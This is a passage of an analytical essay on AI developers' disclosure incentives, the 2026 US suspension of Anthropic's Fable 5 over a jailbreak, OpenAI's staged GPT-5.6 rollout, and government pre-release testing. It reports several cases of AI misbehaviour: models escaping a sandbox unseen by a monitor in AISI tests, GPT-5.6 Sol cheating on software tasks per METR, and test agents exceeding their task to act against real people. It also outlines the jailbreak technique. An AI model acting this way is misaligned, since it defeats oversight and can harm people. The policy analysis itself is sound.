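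Everyone's quality is now known, even without a disclosure law. If AI worked like this, governments could learn a lot from what a system card left out.

### Why silence tells outsiders less about AI

Grossman's argument depends on claims being easy to check. He contrasted a diamond's weight, which can be measured, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. Sam Altman's comparison of GPT-5 to an adviser with a doctorate is closer to the doctor's claim. Even a precise claim is hard to check before release, because outsiders can't run the model. After release they can, but thorough tests cost money, and it may be too late to prepare.

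Outsiders also don't know which tests a developer has run, whereas Milgrom's buyers can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) studied why managers might withhold information whose release would not hurt their company's earnings. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, explains one of Dye's answers. Some managers have no information and cannot prove it, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them.

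In the example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer has not tested its model. Developers with average or strong results still publish them. The silent group is now made up of untested models (50% of all models, worth $20 on average) and models that tested weak (about 17%, worth $10). Customers will pay

(0.5 × $20 + 0.167 × $10) / 0.667 = $17.50

A developer that hides a weak result therefore gets $17.50 instead of $10. If the chance that it has not tested falls to 10%, hiding the result gets it only $12.50. So outsiders can learn more from a missing result when they know that a test took place.

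Inconclusive tests also help developers hide bad findings. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that a seller can hide a bad finding if buyers know that the seller's tests sometimes give no clear answer. Many tests for dangerous capabilities are sometimes inconclusive, particularly those with only ten attempts.

Too much information can also be a problem. In Milgrom's model, when a buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman reports the most favorable ones. A sensible buyer then assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. System cards can be very long, and most people see only the handful of scores in the announcement. They could reasonably assume that the scores left out are no better than the worst one shown.

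### Good news for customers, bad news for regulators

A larger difference between apples and frontier models is that a model's skill at hacking may attract regulators as well as security companies, whereas nobody restricts a merchant for having too many apples.

In the version where every developer knows its model's quality and can prove it, suppose that proof of a strong model now leads officials to impose restrictions that cost the developer $25 a month per customer. Revealing the model's strength would leave the developer with $5, less than the $10 that even a weak model brings, so it stays silent. The developer with the weak model also stays silent. Customers can't tell the two apart and pay $20 on average, so a developer with an average model gains nothing by revealing its quality either. As a result, officials can't distinguish the model they most need to know about from the least capable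 one.

Smith's notes describe a related result from 1990. A company may disclose only moderate results when good news would make another party more likely to harm it. A developer in that position would advertise steady progress and not disclose a jump in capability.

Real developers have been more open than the example suggests. OpenAI publicly rated GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity, and Anthropic described Mythos Preview's abilities in alarming terms. The example leaves out reputation and the risk of lawsuits over concealment, which Smith says are reasons managers in other industries often disclose bad news. It also assumes that a strong result reliably brings restrictions. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that on June 22 OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber that scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared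 with 83.8% for Mythos 5. Anthropic was fighting export controls on its models at the time, and Axios could not find out why OpenAI had been able to release its model.

Forcing companies to say more can have the opposite effect. A firm that must tell the whole truth about a subject or say nothing may choose to say nothing, when it would otherwise have shared part of the truth, according to Stanford GSB's description of work on half-truths by the economists Anne Beyer and Ronald Dye.

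### What withholding a model costs

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is a sacrifice that is worth making for someone telling the truth but not for someone bluffing. A warning alone is close to cheap talk. Withholding a model can be a costly signal, but only if the developer gives up more than it gains in attention.

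Here is an invented case of a developer that could hold a model back for six months:

| Effect of withholding | Dangerous model | Harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| Sales lost | −$200 million | −$200 million |
| Value of the attention | +$50 million | +$50 million |
| Lawsuits and lost trust avoided | +$250 million | 0 |
| Net result | +$100 million | −$150 million |

With these numbers, a developer withholds the model only if it is dangerous, so outsiders should take the decision seriously. If the attention were worth $250 million instead, withholding would pay in both cases and would tell outsiders nothing. In general, let R be the sales lost, A the value of the attention and H the harm to itself that the developer avoids by not selling a dangerous model. Withholding separates the two kinds of model only when

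A < R < A + H

GPT-2 did badly on this test. OpenAI would normally have given the model away, so R was probably close to zero. OpenAI may have been sincere, but outsiders could not infer that from the cost of its decision.

Mythos Preview is a better case because Anthropic had paying customers and gave up general sales of its best model. But it kept selling its other models, charged Glasswing partners once their credits ran out, and gave up only about two months of general sales before Fable 5. A shortage of computing power would also have made R smaller, since a company loses little by turning away customers it can't serve. Anthropic hasn't published enough for outsiders to calculate R.

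The attention may also have been unusually valuable. *Fortune* reported that Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026, less than three weeks after it opened Mythos access to individual applicants. A company preparing to sell shares has reason to want investors to think its technology is far ahead, but it also has reason to avoid exaggeration, because investors can sue over misleading claims. The timing shows that Anthropic had a motive to attract attention, but it would have had that motive even if the warning were entirely true.

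### OpenAI's change of course in April 2026

According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), Altman called the limits on Mythos Preview "clearly incredible marketing" and compared them to threatening to drop a bomb on people while offering to sell them a bomb shelter for $100 million. The comparison was a little unfair, since the $100 million was the value of credits Anthropic was giving to partners. Altman also suggested that some people in the industry used safety to justify keeping AI in few hands, and said OpenAI would lean toward broader releases.

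Shopifreaks published its account on April 22. On April 30 Altman announced that OpenAI would offer GPT-5.5 Cyber first to "critical cyber defenders", who had to apply with their credentials and planned uses. AIChief's *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too* reproduces TechCrunch's story about the change.

Altman could criticize a rival at little risk to OpenAI. OpenAI's restriction of its specialized hacking model is better evidence of what the company believed, because it turned customers away and made Altman look inconsistent. It suggests that OpenAI thought hacking tools of this kind needed limits, even though it had a strong incentive to dismiss the danger as marketing. The evidence isn't conclusive, because OpenAI may also have seen how well exclusivity had worked for Anthropic and copied it. The reversal was also only partial, since a company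 can limit a specialized hacking model and still favor broad access to its ordinary ones.

### Choosing the best score

A developer can mislead people without saying anything false, by choosing which results to publish. Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking, lets users enter a question and pick the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could privately test several versions of a model there and withdraw any scores they disliked. It identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

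The best of many scores is usually too high, because it reflects luck as well as quality. If 27 versions were equally good, and random error gave their ratings a standard deviation of 10 points, the top version would on average score about 20 points above its true rating. In a real case the versions differ, so some of the top version's lead would be real. New votes on the chosen version would remove the part that was due to luck.

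The same paper found that companies with more data from the Arena could train for its style of question. It estimated that even limited extra data could raise scores by up to 112% on a test resembling the Arena, without a matching gain in general quality. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) used these findings 18 months later to argue that such rankings measure how persuasive a typical user finds an answer, and provide little information about performance on long or consequential work.

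Selective reporting could also make a model look less capable in a safety test. A developer that wanted to avoid restrictions could run a hacking test with several setups and report only the one in which the model did worst. In either case, readers need to know how many versions and setups the developer tried.

### Famous problems as benchmarks

Mathematics seems to give outsiders a way to check developers' claims, because they can check a proof. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that by 2026 AI companies were racing to solve famous open problems to demonstrate their models. On September 8 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and is one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize.

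Three days later, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) posted a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics. They objected that using famous problems as a benchmark was harming their field. Solving such a problem had long been a sign of new understanding, which was the real goal, and mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching the ideas. The medalists complained that companies often rushed to announce solutions without properly explaining them or crediting earlier work.

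The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, but some mathematicians disagreed. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind predicted in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the objections "will not age well". Nguyen argued that the idea of mathematical understanding has always changed, and that people can study a machine's proof together, as they already do with human proofs too long for one person to absorb.

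For anyone judging launch claims, the most useful part of the declaration may be the medalists' concession that AI could now solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics. They had no reason to flatter the companies they were criticizing, so this is stronger evidence of ability than a company's own announcement. Green (2026) makes a similar point about danger in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*. Green introduced a letter from 42 mathematicians alarmed by the speed of AI development and answered the charge of company hype by saying that mathematicians could see the progress independently. Tao supported the letter but was not eligible to sign it because he had worked with AI companies.

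A correct proof doesn't show how many other problems the model failed to solve, how much the attempt cost or how much people helped. Developers can take a long time to publish those details. Scientific American notes that Google DeepMind took more than a year to publish the methods behind AlphaProof, a system that had solved three difficult competition problems in 2024.

### Telling a candid warning from marketing

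The most useful evidence that a model is dangerous is something its developer would be unlikely to produce if the model were harmless. A private warning to a government or a software maker is a good example, because it brings no publicity. The developer could still be trying to win influence, so the content of the warning matters. A list of working attacks that the recipient can reproduce is stronger evidence than a general statement that the technology is frightening, because it is hard to fake. Anthropic's reports of specific flaws to software makers therefore make its claims more credible.

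Admissions that weaken the headline are also informative. Anthropic disclosed how much Mythos Preview's Firefox score depended on two flaws, a detail that a company interested only in publicity would have left out. A list of every test the company planned, with the results of each, would be better still, because readers could see what was missing.

Outsiders can also learn from what a developer does when its warning becomes inconvenient. Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale only a week after writing that it knew of no strong enough safeguards. If it had published the test results that changed its mind, outsiders could have judged whether the safeguards had improved or Anthropic had lowered its standard. A developer could also promise to pay for damage if its safeguards fail. Grossman saw warranties as a substitute for proof when buyers can't inspect quality but can see when a product breaks. Such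 a promise would be much more expensive for a company that doubted its safeguards than for one with good reason to trust them.

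## Fable 5 and GPT-5.6: the US government intervenes in two releases

In June 2026 the US government intervened in two frontier releases within two weeks. On June 12 it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had come out three days earlier, and Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. Officials then asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of customers first, and OpenAI agreed. The government had never taken either step before.

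### What officials knew before June 9

Anthropic told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on June 9, and officials did not object, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic says that the US government and the UK's AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

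*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations that would get Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China.

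### The warning from Amazon

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) in Fable 5 and reported it to Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who heard about the jailbreak the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models were a concern. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

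Accounts of June 12 differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. According to Fortune (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic evidently did decline to withdraw the model, but it is unclear how much time and information it had when it did so.

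The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a license for any foreign national to access either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it had shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix any flaws. It had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic called this a narrow jailbreak, as opposed to a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

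Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

On June 30, Anthropic disclosed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Its first statement had not mentioned this code. But Anthropic tried the same task on at least eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same demonstration.

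The administration described the jailbreak as much more serious. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". An official told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic's tests are good evidence that what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 was harmless. They are weaker evidence about what an attacker could have got with the same technique. Haiku 4.5 can exploit the flaw used in the tests, so the flaw is too easy to show what a far stronger model would do with harder code. Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities unique to its Mythos-class models, but it gave no results on harder code, and the government published no tests.

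### What changed before Fable 5 returned

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by June 14, but two days later the talks had stalled. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), on June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

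The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if the government was mainly worried about who could use the models, since it knew who the Mythos 5 users were.

The technical fix was fairly small. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that CAISI, which tests models for the Commerce Department, examined both the new safeguards and those in place when the department issued its order, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

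Anthropic also agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seen by Reuters (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick warned that the department could bring the controls back. Anthropic said it would give government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, along with staff and computing power.

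It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreaks. The draft criteria are how far a jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. It might score higher on the last, since asking a model to fix code takes little skill. The two sides had no agreed scale on June 12, so they could not settle whether the problem was minor.

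### The legal power behind the order

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a license for a particular export, effective immediately. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

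The regulation on military intelligence was an odd choice, because it concerns particular countries, while the order covered foreign nationals from every country. It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it, because a customer abroad receives the model's answers but not its parameters. The Commerce Department published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

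The government could reply that a foreign company might copy a model by training its own on the model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to a similarly indirect process, working backward from object code (the form of a program that a computer runs) to the original source code. A skilled person can sometimes do this, yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code.

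Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the legal framework plausible at first sight. Export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might qualify. But that would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not stop such answers, which was in dispute.

On June 18 two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick 12 questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They requested the technical evidence and asked whether other public models had the same abilities. Five days later Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

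In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through a review by other departments and did not need one. He denied that the letter was "based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said the government had evaluated the risks itself, and named CAISI as the office responsible for such assessments. But the day after Jassy's call, officials demanded that Anthropic withdraw the models, so any evaluation of the jailbreak itself must have been very quick.

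### GPT-5.6: a request before launch

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before the order against Anthropic, and officials had already seen what the model could do, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit the first release. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. On June 24, Lutnick spoke to Sam Altman to make sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

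The preview began on June 26. The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners had access. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI supplied names, the government gave feedback, and customers needed government clearance. In its own announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI says only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Neither account explains what would have happened if OpenAI had disagreed with an official about a customer.

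OpenAI published more about the danger than the government did. Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third as many output tokens. In tests on Chrome and Firefox, it found flaws and built parts of an attack but did not complete a working one on its own. OpenAI concluded that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks from start to finish.

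CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. GPT-5.6 went on general release on July 9. According to Fortune (2026), Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, but he did not describe them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the review made the model safer. Some of the changes may have loosened its safeguards, since OpenAI had said it would use the preview to find where those safeguards blocked legitimate work.

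Altman told employees that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI objected publicly that the arrangement kept the best tools from ordinary customers and from people defending computer networks, but said it had agreed because this looked like the best route to a general release within weeks. The company had an obvious commercial reason to object, but its point about defenders is fair if its test results are right. By September Altman was more positive, and called the voluntary review of a later model, Astra, a "productive process" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

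### Was the second intervention voluntary?

After reports that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, a White House official said "No such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*. The official pointed out that Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2 to set up voluntary testing, rules out mandatory licensing.

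Other officials made it sound less voluntary. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* quotes Lutnick's announcement that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit their models if they did not cooperate voluntarily. OpenAI received its request while Anthropic's best public model was still offline, so it had good reason to think refusing would hurt its business.

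| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hours | A request before launch, after earlier talks |
| Cost to users | Customers lost a product they were already using for about 18 days | Most customers waited 13 days for a new product |
| Stated reason | A jailbreak that threatened national security | "Mythos-like" hacking ability and the need to check safeguards |
| Evidence published at the time | None from the government; a short rebuttal from Anthropic | None from the government; test results from OpenAI |
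| Legal basis | An export-control letter | None; officials called it voluntary |

Withdrawing a model disrupts users more than delaying its release, because businesses build products around the models already available to them. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Legion told the court that losing Fable 5 was eroding its viability. Customers could switch to Anthropic's older models, but Greenberg Traurig advised them in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to find every internal tool that relied on the suspended models and check their legal obligations before switching.

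The order also alarmed allies. Some European lawmakers called it proof that Washington had a "kill switch" for technology Europe depends on. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis argues that the United States was not deliberately targeting Europe, but a European hospital that lost access would have had the same problem whatever the intent.

### The case for acting fast

Fable 5's safeguards were the main barrier between ordinary users and hacking abilities that Anthropic had called too dangerous for general release. If the jailbreak had been as serious as Sacks said, attackers could have used it immediately, and withdrawing the model later would not have undone the damage. The warning also came from a credible source, Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose money if the government overreacted, although it also competes with Anthropic in some areas.

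Officials did not need to be sure that the jailbreak was serious. Suppose a serious one would cause $2 billion of harm a day, and shutting the model off would cost users $50 million a day. A shutdown is then worthwhile if the chance of a serious jailbreak is above

$50 million / $2 billion = 2.5%

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a short suspension on thin evidence can be reasonable, and why it should end once testing brings the chance below 2.5%. Anthropic said on the first evening that weaker models could find the same flaws, and CAISI could have checked that within days. Unless the government had evidence it hasn't published, an 18-day suspension is hard to defend as an emergency measure.

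It is even harder to see why a jailbreak in Fable 5 justified cutting off Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had no cybersecurity safeguards to get around, and only approved partners could use it. The government may have been worried about the foreign organizations on Anthropic's list, but it could have restricted only those and let American defenders keep working.

Asking before launch avoids most of these harms, because officials have time to run tests and nobody loses a tool they already rely on. However, it works only if the developer comes forward and the tests find the problem. Anthropic did come forward, but the government's testing of Fable 5 before launch did not prevent the crisis.

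### The case against deciding one model at a time

Rasser argues that the process was flawed even if the government's technical case was sound. One company's private report led to a worldwide shutdown, without independent validation or a public record. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan add that without published criteria or a right of appeal, officials can favor some companies over others.

Anthropic had particular reason to worry about this. The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label had come out of a dispute over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against retaliation, because OpenAI had no such dispute and still had to wait. But OpenAI got weeks of discussion and Anthropic got hours, although both had told officials about their models in advance. The reason may be that Fable 5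 was already on sale, but outsiders can't tell because there is no published standard to compare the decisions against.

The way Anthropic described its models at launch may also have played a part. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it. Girnus has a point, since Anthropic's warnings made the order easier to justify, but that also gives the next developer a reason to say less about its model's risks.

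The public learned very little about the risk from either decision. The government did not explain what the jailbreak could do, or what requirements GPT-5.6 had to meet before its general release. A hospital deciding whether to speed up its software updates could see that officials were alarmed, but not whether attackers could now do anything new. Independent testers were more informative. METR, for example, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment.

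### The five dates

| Event in 2026 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer learns what the model can do | By May, when Anthropic was expanding its safeguards team for the launch | Months before release, since an early tester had used it for that long |
| The US government learns | Weeks before June 9 | Before June 12, more than 27 days ahead |
| The public learns | June 9, 0 days ahead | June 25, from press reports, 14 days ahead |
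| The model becomes generally available | June 9, with a break from June 12 to July 1 | July 9 |
| Another developer has a comparable model | June 26, when the GPT-5.6 preview began | Already by June 9, with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |

The last row is approximate, because GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to be slightly behind Mythos 5 at hacking. The public also had some warning of Fable 5, despite the zero in the table, because it had known about Anthropic's Mythos-class models since March 26. The two weeks' notice for GPT-5.6 was mostly a side effect of the government's request. Without that request, OpenAI would probably have announced and released the model on the same day.

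## Testing by governments in the United States and Britain

When US officials intervened over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, they were still designing a standard process for testing models before release. President Trump had ordered one on June 2, 2026, ten days before the action against Anthropic. By then, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had been testing frontier models for more than two years. Both governments rely on developers to hand over their models voluntarily, but AISI tests for a wider range of dangers and tells the public much more.

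### The process in Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with "covered frontier models", whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold. The process has five steps:

1. The Treasury and the security agencies develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability and a threshold.
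2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is above the threshold.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting officials such as the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.
4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
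5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are a maximum, and a draft from May reportedly allowed 90. The period ends when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. If public release came 60 days after that, the government could have the model up to 90 days before the public. But section 3 sets no minimum length for the partners' stage, so a developer could follow every step and still put the model on sale a day after the partners got it.

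Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing of new models. This gives developers only limited protection, because the government keeps its powers under other laws, such as the export rules that the Commerce Department used against Fable 5. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a hospital that failed to become a trusted partner could not sue under it.

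In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the process could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria for covered models were too narrow, or if the review was too short. It also questioned the funding for the clearinghouse that the order calls for. The clearinghouse would confirm software flaws and coordinate patches, so that test results could help organizations such as banks and power companies. The Treasury was supposed to set it up but had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget.

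### A framework that stayed secret

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes an official saying that agencies had met the deadline and were discussing next steps, but quotes no text from the framework. The government did not disclose the document, the tests or the starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

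The nonprofit Protect Democracy had requested the document on August 7 and then sued to get it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It also wanted to know who the trusted partners were, what terms companies had to accept to join the clearinghouse, and what legal authority the government was relying on.

In September the White House science office released 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. The AI researcher Gary Marcus reviewed them in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) and learned little except that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussions.

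On October 30 the government refused to release any of another 30 records, totaling 60 pages, according to *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The article, from the small news site Bot Mutiny, cites the government's letter. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says the government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

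The government did have to list the records it was withholding. One is a seven-page document dated July 31, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, information that other laws protect, and internal deliberations. Another is a May 24 draft of the executive order, which might show how the order changed before Trump signed it.

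### What happened to CAISI

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, had access to models long before the order. Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave its parent agency access to major new models "prior to and following their public release", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. In 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, joined AISI in testing an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The two institutes published a joint report that November, covering biology, hacking, software development and the model's safeguards. But the agreements did not require publication, so the public depended on officials choosing to share what they found.

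CAISI apparently stopped publishing assessments of leading models in June 2026. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, cited a report, based on unnamed sources, that the administration had told CAISI to stop. The Associated Press later supported part of this claim. Its November story, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader.

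CAISI kept testing, but the public learned of its favorable opinion of Fable 5's safeguards from Anthropic, which wanted to put the model back on sale. A published assessment would have let outsiders see what CAISI had tested and whether it had any reservations.

The White House has also taken more control of the unit, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan for three senior staff to report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

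Kratsios and Cairncross run the two offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Having testers report to them should get urgent findings to decision-makers faster. It could also make testers less willing to report results their superiors don't want to hear, and outsiders are less likely to notice such pressure when the results stay secret.

### How AISI gets models and what it publishes

AISI has no legal right to test a model before release, so it has to agree with each developer on what it receives and for how long. Leading developers have let it test models before release since the British government set it up in 2023.

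AISI at first kept most of its results private. It now publishes detailed reports on some models, including one on Claude Mythos Preview in April, and combines results from many models to show trends.

AISI sometimes does not disclose whose model it tested. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings, mentions a model code-named DERWENT whose developer AISI did not name. The experiment tested whether models could break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, DERWENT succeeded in 32% of the attempts it carried out. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45%, while earlier models succeeded in less than 15%.

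Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, and the 45% leaves those out. As a share of all runs, its success rate was

(1 − 0.64) × 0.45 ≈ 16%

The 16% figure is how often the tested model both tried and succeeded, but an attacker who had found a way to stop the refusals would care about the 45%. Readers can compare the two figures only because AISI reported the refusals.

AISI has also published its own mistakes. In August it reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their assigned task and taken sustained action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and changed how it designs them. It was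 ready to resume most testing by October 1. The changes seem necessary, though a test with less internet access may reveal less about what an attacker could do with the model.

### The US request to go first

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request, which came from Cairncross's office, according to The Next Web's *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (2026). The stated reason was to make sure US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

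A senior US official said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the policy did not prevent AISI from helping to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the model launched.

Anthropic seems to have complied with the request. It had already limited Mythos 5.1 to a group of US organizations, and it said it was working with the government to widen access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model.

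OpenAI declined to comment, so its response is less clear. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, two days before the request became public. AISI could presumably still test the public versions like any other customer, but it could not warn anyone before release.

The US government had a reasonable interest in protecting its own networks quickly, and most of the leading developers are American. But giving AISI a model doesn't give attackers access to it unless AISI loses control of it. Waiting could also leave AISI very little time. If US officials used their full 30 days, AISI would not start until the trusted partners could receive the model, unless the developer agreed to delay. The request also shut out the only one of the two institutes that still published its findings,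 since CAISI had stopped.

The administration reversed its request within weeks. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, describes the change, based on an October 11 report in the *Telegraph*. AISI's results for the pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 are good evidence that Anthropic resumed sharing models, but they don't show whether OpenAI did. Another request from Washington could interrupt access again.

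### What tests before release can miss

A skilled government team can miss a dangerous capability even when the developer cooperates. Automated hacking tests should fit into 30 days, though testers may not have time to repeat the longest ones often enough to catch rare successes. Uplift studies need human participants, so they are harder to finish in that time.

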